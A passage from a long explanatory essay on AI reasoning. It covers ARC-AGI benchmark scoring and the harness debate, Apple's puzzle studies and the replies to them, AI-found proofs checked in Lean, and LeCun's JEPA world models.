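           . . . . . . . . .
           . . . . . . . . .
           . . . Y . Y . . .
           . . . . . . . . .
           . . . . Y . . . .
```

The output is three times as wide and as tall as the input and can be divided into nine 3×3 blocks. Wherever the input has a yellow cell, the matching block contains a small copy of the whole input, and the other blocks stay black. Simply enlarging the input would instead turn each yellow cell into a solid yellow block. The remaining pairs follow the same rule with other patterns and colors. The solver must then get all 81 cells of a new output right.

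Version 3 replaces the puzzles with 135 small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colors and is told which actions are available, but not what they do or how to win. In a game called ls20, pressing the direction keys moves a small block through a maze and uses up energy. When the block crosses a certain tile, a symbol in the corner of the screen rotates. A box elsewhere in the maze contains a similar symbol, and the block can enter the box only when the two symbols match. The player has to work out that the corner symbol is a key and the box is a lock, then rotate the key the right number of times and reach the lock before the energy runs out. Later levels add other ways to change the key.

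The ARC Prize Foundation calculates in its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that random play wins even the easy first level of the game ls20 once in 355 attempts. Of the 13 people who tried the game in the foundation's tests, six finished all seven levels.

### How version 3 is scored

For each level that an AI system completes, its score is

S = (h / a)², up to a maximum of 1.15.

Here *a* is the number of actions the system took, and *h* is the median number taken by first-time human players who completed the level. If the human median is 20 actions and the system takes 25, its score is (20/25)² = 0.64, or 64 percent. With 40 actions it would score 25 percent, and with 200 it would score 1 percent.

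Later levels count more toward a game's score. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15, so a 64 percent score on the last level adds about 21 points to the score. ARC Prize also caps the game's score according to the levels completed, so a system that finishes only the first four cannot exceed 10/15, or 66.7 percent. The final result is the average over all games.

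The score counts only actions in the game. A system can reason for any length of time before each move without lowering its score, and the formula does not include how much its developers trained it beforehand. The score therefore measures one part of Chollet's definition, the experience a system needs within a new game, and the test relies on the novelty of the games to address the rest of the definition.

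### The grid puzzles, 2019 to 2026

In the first public contest, in 2020, the best of 913 teams solved about 20 percent of the private version 1 puzzles. Its program tried vast numbers of combinations of hand-written operations. Language models did worse, and Chollet noted that their scores rose from 0 percent with GPT-3 to 5 percent with GPT-4o over four years. In 2024 he and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop launched the ARC Prize Foundation, and an entry in its contest that year scored 53.5 percent. The key technique was test-time training, in which a system trains briefly on each puzzle's examples before answering.

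On December 20, 2024, the foundation announced that OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering, had scored 75.7 percent within a computing limit of $10,000 and 87.5 percent with 172 times as much computing power. In the announcement, which Willison (2024) quotes, Chollet called this a "surprising and important step-function increase" and said that people would need to update their intuitions about AI. OpenAI had trained o3 on the public practice puzzles, which have the same format as the test puzzles, but not on the test puzzles themselves.

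Scaling up pre-training had barely raised the scores, and the *ARC-AGI-3* paper reports that models without a reasoning stage still did poorly on version 1 in March 2026. The training o3 received after pre-training had given it an ability that Chollet thought earlier language models lacked.

Version 2 followed in March 2025, with puzzles that combine several rules and take people about 300 seconds on average, compared with 30 for version 1. According to The Decoder's *Francois Chollet on the end of scaling*, GPT-4.5 scored 0 percent and o3 scored 1 to 2 percent. A team from the chipmaker Nvidia won that year's contest with 24.03 percent, at a cost of $0.20 per puzzle. The team had trained a small model on many artificial puzzles and added test-time training.

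Faisal (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2026* that the 2026 winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25 percent and that four teams passed the 85 percent needed for the grand prize. Contest entries must run offline on limited hardware, and ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* lists a computing budget of $50 for 120 puzzles, or about $0.42 each. Commercial models had already reached this level, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5 percent in July.

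Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes another leading system. Several copies of an open language model each write candidate programs for transforming the grids and run them on the examples. Another agent then inspects the results and revises the answers. The system scored 87.22 percent on the public leaderboard for version 2, which Frieder attributes to many complementary choices rather than any one component.

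The foundation suspects that practice explains part of the rise. A developer can have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the ones that worked. The foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think with grids of numbers and mentioned neither colors nor ARC-AGI, but the model still called 3 green and 6 magenta, which matches the benchmark's color code. This shows that the model's training data included a lot of ARC-AGI material, though it doesn't show how much that material raised its score.

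### What the puzzles require

AlexNot, a program with no neural network, gives a different kind of evidence. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes how it searches for the program that best compresses a puzzle's examples. In the puzzle above, "put a copy of the input wherever the input has a colored cell" is much shorter than a list of 81 cells for every example, so this kind of search would rank it higher. AlexNot starts with a set of candidate programs, varies the more promising ones and repeats. Hand-written detectors for core knowledge, such as shapes and symmetry, guide the search.

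AlexNot solved 13.33 percent of the public version 2 puzzles, using 30 seconds of ordinary processor time and $0.000035 per puzzle, which is over 5,000 times cheaper than the 2025 winner. Some of the puzzles evidently require neither a neural network nor much computing power, so a system can solve a fair number of them without being broadly intelligent.

AlexNot is far behind the 2026 winners, so its result doesn't show that symbols alone are enough, and Case and Danger themselves reject a return to purely symbolic AI. Combined, AlexNot and Nvidia's 2025 system scored 31.53 percent on the contest leaderboard, which suggests that the two solve partly different puzzles. That result and Frieder's use of a language model to write exact programs both fit Marcus's case for hybrids.

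### Version 3 and the harness dispute

When version 3 launched on March 25, 2026, the four leading models the foundation tested scored between 0.1 and 0.5 percent. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8 percent on July 9, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 percent on July 24. On September 3, the foundation reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard harness and 99.9 percent with another.

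The foundation had wanted to use as little harness as possible, reasoning that an AGI would not need outside help designed for the task. It also had evidence that scores achieved with such help could be misleading. Researchers at Duke University had built a harness around Claude Opus 4.6 while looking at three public games. It raised the model's score from 0 to 97.1 percent on a variant of another game, tr87, but left it at 0 on bp35. Zeng, Wang and colleagues later got almost perfect scores on the public games (*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, 2026). Their harness makes the model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what has happened so far and use it to plan. When a game scored below 80, they reran it with another model or setting and kept the better result, but the human testers did not get a second chance.

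In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI complained that the standard harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still read its past moves and brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized the oldest messages instead of deleting them, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and it wrote a sixth as much text.

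The second GPT-6 Astra test used the same two features, which any OpenAI customer can turn on. Unlike a harness designed around ARC-AGI, they contain no hints about the games. The headline figures also come from different effort settings. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that at maximum effort, the model scored 62.7 percent in the first test, at a cost of $26,098, and 98.6 percent in the second, at $17,332. At high effort, it scored 54.8 percent in the first, at $40,705, and 99.9 percent in the second, at $18,817. Better play costs less because the model finishes the games in fewer moves.

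Later models show similar gaps. In this table, the standard scores for the last three models come from Faisal, and the best scores come from ARC Prize's *Results* and its GPT-6 Astra report.

| Model | Date in 2026 | Standard harness | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September 3 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 13 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 9 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
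| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 17 | 70.3% | 100% |

The standard score measures how well a model plays when it must rely on the notes it chooses to write. It is the better figure for comparing models because the conditions are the same for all of them. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticizes news coverage, including the site's own, for comparing GPT-6 Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent. On the standard score, the figures are 62.7 and 7.8 percent, which is still an eightfold rise in two months.

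The higher score measures how well the model plays when it can also build on its earlier reasoning. The Next Web points out that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7 percent this way even with its reasoning effort set to "none", and concludes that the harness mattered more than the reasoning. But the harness supplied only memory, and the model still had to work out each game's rules.

### Comparing the model with a person

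The harness that preserves reasoning allows a fairer comparison with people. Someone playing ls20 remembers why they walked to a tile three moves ago, while a model in the standard harness is like a player with amnesia who relies on a notebook. A person or a model might learn to keep an excellent notebook, but the foundation did not ask its human testers to play that way.

The foundation also reports that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 percent of levels. If this covers all levels, it must come from the runs with preserved reasoning, because beating the median that often would give a total score above 90 percent. The comparison counts only actions and leaves out cost, which was about $340 per game for the model's best run. The foundation paid its human testers roughly $15 to $20 per game.

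The human standard of 100 percent is also higher than an average person's score. "100 percent solvable by humans" means that at least two people finished each game, usually out of about ten. In the data from ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, people finished 145 of 342 attempts at the public games, or 42 percent, and OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score 48 percent on those games. The private games are harder, so GPT-6 Astra's 62.7 percent on them is probably better than an average person would do, even with the harness that handicaps it.

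A LessWrong commenter, momom2, called the original contrast between 100 percent for humans and under 1 percent for AI "basically p-hacking", meaning that the foundation had picked a measure that guaranteed the result. The criticism of the 100 percent is fair, since the median comes only from people who succeeded, but the gap at launch was real. The foundation stops a run at five times the human number of actions, so any completed level earns at least about 4 percent. The best model scored 0.5 percent in total, so it completed at most roughly an eighth of the levels, weighted by difficulty.

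People also see a colored picture, while the models receive a grid of numbers, which may put the models at a disadvantage. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that perception, not planning, determines scores on version 3, although the Duke result on tr87 shows that a model can play at least some games well from numbers alone. However, the human testers had never seen an ARC-AGI game, while a model may have practiced on thousands of imitations, an advantage that neither harness corrects for.

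### What remains before AGI

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing on GPT-6 Astra with the words "Welcome to the AGI era" (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). The foundation said it was not claiming the model was AGI, and Knoop wrote that the evidence for calling it AGI was still lacking. Chollet and the foundation define AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The games sample a narrow range of those skills. They have fixed rules, wait for the player to move and usually take a person less than 20 minutes.

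The foundation was most impressed by how GPT-6 Astra kept track of the games. It built symbolic world models, which are written rules and symbols it could use to predict the effect of each move. In a game called s5i5, it recorded the level, the direction a hub was facing and the lengths of several mechanisms in a shorthand it had made up. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, found this "extraordinarily vindicating" after years of arguing for such models, but said the key question was how robust the ability is. He expects trouble with open-ended real-world tasks. The notes apply only to the current game and do not change the model's weights, so this is not yet continual learning.

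Faisal reports that the foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 to test what it calls the "invention gap", the difference between applying known ideas and creating new ones. The foundation will need to define the gap carefully. It accepts that models can work through open mathematical problems once someone has stated them formally, and some of the resulting proofs would count as inventive if a person had written them. The remaining gap may lie more in choosing which problems to work on and how to state them.

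### Did the tests refute a limit?

One reading is that the models did learn something new. In the spring of 2026, the foundation still described leading models as limited to the kinds of reasoning they had trained on. Within six months, a model was working out the rules and goals of hidden games in fewer moves than most people who finish them. The foundation had designed those games to be unlike the public ones, so memorized solutions cannot explain the scores. Practice on imitation games might explain them, but only if it taught the model a general method for learning unfamiliar games. Lake and Baroni's network learned to recombine new words through this kind of practice, and few people would call that cheating.

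The other reading is that each version tested only part of what Chollet meant by intelligence. The best evidence is that high scores on version 2 did not carry over to version 3. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5 percent on version 2 and 7.8 percent on version 3. Harnesses account for some of that gap, but other models show it too. In November, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7 percent and 2.6 percent. A perfect score on version 3 may be an equally poor predictor of performance on whatever test comes next.

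The first reading is right about the specific claim that language models cannot learn the rules of something new. The second is right that no score so far establishes general intelligence, because nobody outside the company knows how much ARC-like material a model trained on, and they would need to know that to calculate the denominator in Chollet's own formula. The most informative ARC-AGI-4 results will therefore be the first-day scores of models that developers finished training before they could see what the new tasks look like.

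## Apple's puzzle experiments and the dispute over machine reasoning

Outsiders rarely know what a model was trained on, so it is hard for them to tell whether it reached a correct answer by reasoning or by remembering a similar problem. Researchers at Apple tried to separate the two by changing familiar problems, adding a distraction or making the solution longer. They concluded that language models mostly match patterns from their training data. Critics found mistakes in the experiments, and in 2026 models began to settle famous open problems in mathematics, which is hard to do from memory.

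### The kiwi problem

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 problems from a popular set of arithmetic problems for schoolchildren into templates. They generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers, and tested 25 models. Then they added clauses that sound relevant but don't change the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday. The added clause says that five of Sunday's kiwis are slightly small. The answer is still 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

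| Model | New names and numbers | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 92.7% | 77.4% |
| o1-mini | 94.5% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4o | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| Phi-3-mini | 80.7% | 18.0% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues think the models turned every statement into a mathematical operation because they had learned from problems in which every number matters. For example, the models treated a mention of a discount as a cue to multiply. The researchers also hypothesized more broadly that models cannot reason logically and instead try to reproduce reasoning steps from their training data.

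Some of the evidence is weak. Most models' scores fell slightly when only the names and numbers changed, but critics argued that these drops could be due to chance. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that this follows from the critics' statistical assumptions. They also reported no scores from children, who may also learn to expect that every number in a school problem is needed. Adding an irrelevant clause lowered scores much more, and the extra length alone probably doesn't explain the drop. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) rebuilt the test and found that padding the problems with neutral text changed accuracy by at most 1.6 percentage points.

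### Four puzzles that grow

Apple's better-known study, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), tested "reasoning models", which write out a long chain of thought before answering. It used four puzzles whose rules stay the same as the puzzles get bigger.

| Puzzle | Goal | Shortest solution |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move *n* disks from the first of three pegs to the third | 2ⁿ − 1 moves |
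| Checker Jumping | Swap *n* red and *n* blue checkers in a row with one gap | (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves |
| River Crossing | Ferry *n* actors and their *n* agents across a river, never leaving an actor with a rival agent unless the actor's own agent is present | 11 crossings for 3 pairs |
| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of blocks into a given pattern | Depends on the starting and final patterns |

In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves one disk at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. To move *n* disks, the player moves the *n* − 1 smaller ones to the middle peg, moves the largest disk to the third peg, and then moves the smaller ones on top of it. If M(*n*) is the number of moves, then M(*n*) = 2M(*n* − 1) + 1. One disk takes 1 move, two take 3, three take 7, and *n* disks take 2ⁿ − 1, so ten disks need 1,023 moves. The same method works for any number of disks, but each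 extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves.

The researchers compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its reasoning mode, and DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 with its ordinary model V3. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size, and a simulator checked every move. On the easiest puzzles, the ordinary models matched or beat the reasoning models and wrote less. The reasoning models did better at medium difficulty, and on the hardest puzzles every model's accuracy fell to about zero.

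In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks. R1 solved the puzzle in 18.2 percent of its attempts with eight disks and essentially none with nine. Claude almost always solved the five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, but failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 crossings. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that River Crossing solutions are rarer on the web.

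Two other results seemed more damaging. The models wrote longer chains of thought as the puzzles got harder, but they wrote less near the size where they began to fail, even though they were well below their token limit. And when the prompt included a correct method for solving the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping, the models failed at about the same size as without it. "The Illusion of Thinking" concluded that current approaches might be meeting "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

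### Which replies succeed

In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply that credits Claude Opus with most of the writing, Lawsen (2025) argued that the models had run out of space for their answers. A move takes about ten tokens, so a 12-disk solution needs about 41,000 tokens and a 13-disk solution about 82,000, more than the 64,000 the models could write. Shojaee and colleagues have since dropped the puzzles with more than 12 disks. But most models failed before nine disks, where a full solution needs only about 5,000 tokens.

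Lawsen concedes this and suggests that the models chose to stop early, since one wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". Stopping early would explain unfinished answers but not wrong moves, and with eight disks the first error typically came after about 40 of the 255 moves. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested the space explanation by asking Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. The model still failed consistently from about eight disks.

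The objection to River Crossing is correct. Shojaee and colleagues kept the boat at three seats while adding pairs, which makes the puzzle unsolvable for six or more pairs, and they marked models wrong for not solving it. They have removed those cases, and reply that the models they tested already failed at three pairs. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with three pairs, so not all reasoning models fail there.

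Gemini also solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a four-seat boat, although it struggled with five pairs and three seats. The larger puzzle is easier because two pairs can cross together and one pair can bring the boat back, repeating this until everyone is across. No actor leaves their agent, so the only difficulty is to keep going for 197 crossings. The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of how much thought a puzzle needs.

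In the other experiment, Lawsen asked models for a program that would print the 32,767-move solution for 15 disks. Several did this very accurately in under 5,000 tokens, although Lawsen ran only a few trials. Shojaee and colleagues answer that such programs are all over the web, so a model may be able to write one from memory alone. That's a fair objection to treating the program as proof of reasoning. But failing their own test doesn't prove a lack of reasoning either, because a person who understands the method perfectly would probably make a slip somewhere in 1,023 handwritten moves.

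Most plausibly, the Tower of Hanoi test mainly measured how reliably models carry out a long procedure. This would explain why giving them the method didn't help. It also explains much of the sudden drop in accuracy, because a model that gets each move right 99 percent of the time would solve 53 percent of six-disk puzzles but only 8 percent with eight disks and 0.6 percent with nine. It doesn't explain why the models reasoned less on harder puzzles, but that pattern may depend on the setup. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues had two copies of Gemini work together, the copies kept writing at length on puzzles they could not solve, often moving disks back and forth in loops.

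### A million moves without an error

If unreliable execution is the problem, error correction should help. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) completed the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Their software made a new model call for each move, with only the information needed for that move. It repeated the request until one answer was a set number of votes ahead of every other, and it discarded badly formatted answers, which often contain other mistakes.

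If a single answer is right with probability *p*, and there is only one wrong alternative, the vote picks the right move with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*) / *p*)ᵏ).

With *p* = 0.99 and no voting, the first mistake would come after about 100 moves on average. A lead of three votes gives a 34 percent chance of getting through all the moves without an error, and a lead of four gives 99 percent. These percentages assume the calls err independently. If most of them made the same mistake, the wrong answer would win the vote.

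The result shows that a system built from language models need not break down after a few hundred steps, and achieving it did not require a reasoning model. But people had already divided the puzzle into identical small steps. Few jobs come divided that neatly, and Meyerson and colleagues leave open how a system could find a good division for itself.

### Models from 2026 still slip

Newer models still struggle with long exact calculations when they cannot run code. Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026), in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, gave models a hidden formula to uncover piece by piece. The model sees the pieces found so far and 32 rows of zeros and ones, works out how the known pieces affect each row, and uses what is left over to identify the next piece from 220 possibilities. The formulas are random, so no model can have memorized them.

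| Known pieces | GPT-5.6 Sol, no code | Claude Opus 4.8, no code | GPT-5.6 Sol, with code | Claude Opus 4.8, with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 44 of 50 | 49 of 50 |

Server errors caused four of GPT-5.6 Sol's six failures in the last row. Koplow and colleagues also tested smaller models, letting them keep a program that had just worked but stopping them from running code. The models did no better than guessing on the next piece, so they evidently needed the computer to run the program.

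This supports Marcus's view that exact symbols matter, since the models failed without them. But the models also wrote the programs. With 255 known pieces, the task takes about 4,000 small calculations, and a sensible person would hand those to a computer too.

A simpler test shows models being misled by resemblance. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) used the old riddle about a cowboy who rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday. The trick is that Friday is the horse's name. They then changed the day he leaves to Monday, so that no trick is needed. Across 30 such pairs, nine models got 84.9 percent of the original riddles right but only 50.7 percent of the altered ones. For 100 people, the figures were 50.5 and 80.5 percent. The better a model remembered a riddle, the more likely it was to get the altered version wrong, as one would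 expect if it were matching patterns.

However, the models answered without extended reasoning and had to explain themselves in one sentence. Asking how something ordinary is "possible" also invites a clever answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro avoided the trap most of the time, so the weakness varies between models. The study included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and its results may not hold for the stronger models that have since succeeded them.

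### The proofs of 2026

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) that OpenAI withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, so it solved or made progress on about 9 percent of them. That is a remarkable result for research problems, but the published successes leave out most of the attempts.

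On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and limits how far the number of primes below any given point can differ from a standard estimate. In August, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) had reported a partial result and said the company did not expect the same techniques to lead to a full proof. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting toward one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

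The invariant subspace problem is better evidence of what a model can find by itself. It concerns operators, which are rules that move the points of a space in a regular way. For example, when you rotate a ball, the points on its axis stay on the axis. Mathematicians wanted to know whether every well-behaved operator on a standard kind of infinite-dimensional space, called a Hilbert space, must also keep some smaller part of the space within itself. On December 2, Anthropic released a counterexample, which proves the answer is no. An internal Claude model found the argument, and the company's researchers confirmed it and improved the presentation.

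### What a machine-checked proof establishes

Both Anthropic proofs exist in Lean, a language for writing mathematics precisely enough for a computer to check. The author writes definitions, a statement and a proof, and a small program called a kernel checks that every step follows from the definitions, the axioms and earlier results, regardless of who wrote the proof or how. The Riemann proof has 17 million lines, which is probably more Lean code than people have ever written, according to Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. Independent mathematicians ran the proof through several checkers and every step passed, so nobody has to read it all to know that the hypothesis is true.

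Experts must still confirm that the theorem stated in Lean is the one they meant, as Yates (2026) points out in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*. Suppose someone formalized the conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but accidentally defined "prime" as any whole number above 1. Lean would accept a trivial proof, since 10 = 5 + 5, 12 = 6 + 6 and so on.

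This kind of check takes far less work than reading the proof. *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026), for example, traced every definition in the statement, confirmed that it concerned Hilbert spaces and not an easier related problem, and ran the proof through three separate kernels.

A checked proof doesn't show why a theorem is true, how many attempts failed before it, or how reliable the model is at anything else.

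### What is left of the pattern-matching claim

*GSM-Symbolic* defines logical reasoning as using logical steps to reach a novel goal, and requires novelty to exclude memorized solutions. Finding the invariant subspace counterexample meets that definition, because there was no solution to memorize and Lean confirmed that the steps were valid. Luck is not a serious explanation either, because Lean can only reject bad arguments, not produce good ones. Even Koplow and colleagues, who stress how models fail, accept that such results suggest some ability to reason beyond the training data.

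A critic could still reply that the model recombined patterns at a more abstract level. Mathematicians already had counterexamples for a broader class of spaces, and the model may well have drawn on them. But human mathematicians also build on earlier work. If "pattern matching" includes combining ideas in a new way to settle a decades-old problem, the term no longer implies a limit on what models can do.

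The claim still describes how models often go wrong. They can pick a method because a question looks familiar, and they lose track of long calculations. These failures are compatible with the proofs because a puzzle test measures how often attempts succeed, while a published proof may be the best of thousands of attempts. Someone who needs one proof can discard the failed attempts, but a company that uses a model to answer customers depends on its typical answer.

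### When nobody can check the answer

Automatic checking gives a model a reliable reward during training and catches its mistakes during use, while it can still fix them. A 17-million-line proof with one error in every million lines would contain 17 errors, any of which could ruin it, but Lean would find each one. A lawyer's advice on whether to settle a case has no such check, because the client may never learn what would have happened otherwise. Shojaee and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit to their method, which depends on a simulator that can judge every move. Acemoglu makes much the same distinction between easy and hard tasks for AI.

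In many jobs, a computer can check only part of the work. It can confirm that a program passes its tests, but somebody has to decide whether the tests cover what the customer needs, just as mathematicians have to read the statement of a theorem to see whether it says what was intended.

The mathematics offers some evidence on whether the skill carries over. Only about 45 percent of OpenAI's October papers came with computer-checkable proof code, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), so the model could also write research arguments in ordinary mathematical prose. The invariant subspace paper is only five pages long, and people could follow it. But an expert can still identify right and wrong steps in these arguments, so they are similar to the checkable work on which models train.

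Explaining a proof well is further away, since no program can score an explanation. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge tried to produce a readable version of the Riemann proof and ended up with more than 250,000 pages of what Alpöge called an "unreadable travesty of slop". Any writer might fail with a proof that long, so this single case is only suggestive. Still, the project met the strictest standard in mathematics but failed to produce a readable explanation, which only a human reader could judge.

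## Yann LeCun and Richard Sutton on world models and learning from experience

Yann LeCun and Richard Sutton compare language models with animals, which learn how the world works without reading anything. Unlike Marcus, neither wants to bring back hand-written symbols. LeCun developed the convolutional neural network in the late 1980s, which is still used in phone cameras and medical scanners. Sutton shared the 2024 Turing Award with Andrew Barto for founding modern reinforcement learning. They object to what LLMs learn from, so both could be right about LLMs even if deep learning reached AGI by another route.

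### LeCun's case against learning from text

LeCun spent 12 years as Meta's chief AI scientist and told Mark Zuckerberg in November 2025 that he was leaving. According to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026), he argued at a conference in Paris the following July that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online.

In talks, LeCun has backed this up by comparing how much data a child and a large language model take in. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry roughly 2 million bytes a second, so the child has received about 115 trillion bytes of visual data. A large language model trains on about 30 trillion tokens of 3 bytes each, or 90 trillion bytes, which would take a person over 400,000 years to read.

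Bytes are a poor measure of knowledge, though. Most of what a child sees repeats what they saw a moment earlier, while people usually write things down because a reader might not know them. Children born blind also grow up intelligent despite taking in far fewer bytes. LeCun's argument is stronger as a claim about content than about quantity, because text rarely mentions what everyone knows from handling objects and moving around.

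Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) illustrate the worry in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. They trained a transformer on turn-by-turn directions from New York taxi rides. It gave good routes but did badly when it had to take detours, so it had evidently not learned an accurate street map. 蒋 (2026), in *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进*, a Chinese overview of the field, uses the study to show what a world model would add. But the taxi model was small and trained only on directions, while today's leading models also train on images. LeCun objects to how those models learn from images.

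### Why LeCun doesn't want to predict every pixel

A language model can give a probability to every possible next token because there are only about 100,000 of them. A video has too many possible next frames to list, so a simple alternative is to have the network output a single frame and penalize the squared error of each pixel.

Suppose a ball balanced on a ridge is equally likely to roll left or right, so that a pixel will be either white (1) or black (0). If the network predicts *p*, its expected squared error is ½(1 − *p*)² + ½*p*², which is lowest at *p* = 0.5. The best prediction is therefore gray, and the network learns to produce a blur of the two futures that resembles neither. It also uses much of its capacity on details, such as fluttering leaves, that don't affect any decision.

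Modern video generators avoid the blur by drawing one possible future at random. They can also be useful for planning. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained an agent called Dreamer 4 to find diamonds in the game Minecraft by practicing inside a learned video model. So predicting the details can work, and LeCun's remaining objection is that it's wasteful.

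### How a JEPA works

LeCun's alternative, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), makes its predictions about a summary of the image. *MA-JEPA* (2026) sets out the parts. For a robot arm pushing a block, training goes like this:

1. An encoder, which is a neural network, turns the current camera image into a list of numbers called an embedding.
2. A second network, the predictor, takes this embedding and an action, such as "move left 2 centimeters", and predicts the embedding of the next image.
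3. The arm moves, and an encoder turns the real next image into an embedding.
4. The training program measures the distance between the two embeddings and adjusts the weights to reduce it.

The system never has to redraw the image, so the encoder can drop whatever doesn't help with prediction. But this creates a problem called collapse. If the encoder gave every image the same embedding, every prediction would be perfect and the system would have learned nothing.

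Many JEPAs prevent this with a separate encoder for the real next image, whose weights slowly follow those of the first. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, use a simpler method. LeCun is one of the co-authors. Their training error is

(distance between predicted and actual embedding)² + β × Ω.

The penalty Ω grows as the embeddings of many images depart from a bell-shaped distribution, so it is large when the embeddings are all the same. The number β sets the weight of the penalty and is the only such setting that developers have to tune, compared with six in the earlier method.

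To plan, the system encodes a picture of the goal, such as the block in its target position. *JEPA-x* (2026) describes how the system then runs candidate sequences of actions through the predictor and scores each by how close the predicted result comes to the goal. The arm carries out the start of the best sequence, and the system then takes a new image and plans again. JEPA is itself entirely deep learning, with layers and weights trained to reduce an error, so LeCun's criticism of LLMs gives little support to the claim that deep learning has hit a wall.

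### What JEPAs and AMI Labs have achieved

LeWorldModel has only 15 million weights, and one graphics chip can train it in a few hours. Maes and colleagues report that it plans up to 48 times faster than world models built on large pre-trained networks, and that it detects when objects do something physically implausible. But in a comparison in *UniJEPA* (2026), LeWorldModel succeeded at 68.9 percent of planning tasks, slightly fewer than the 71.2 percent for Meta's larger, slower V-JEPA 2. UniJEPA reached 75.8 percent at almost LeWorldModel's speed, though UniJEPA's developers ran the comparison.

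Some evidence also supports the idea that a system should predict summaries. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of world models, cites an experiment in which a video model's internal states became useful for choosing actions when the model was trained to predict, but not when it was trained to reconstruct images.

The best-known robot result came in 2025 from Meta's V-JEPA 2, which learned from more than a million hours of internet video and then about 62 hours of robot recordings. It controlled robot arms in two laboratories it had no recordings from, and picked up and placed unfamiliar objects in 65 to 80 percent of attempts. That is impressive for so little robot data, but moving a cup across a table is much easier than cleaning a kitchen.

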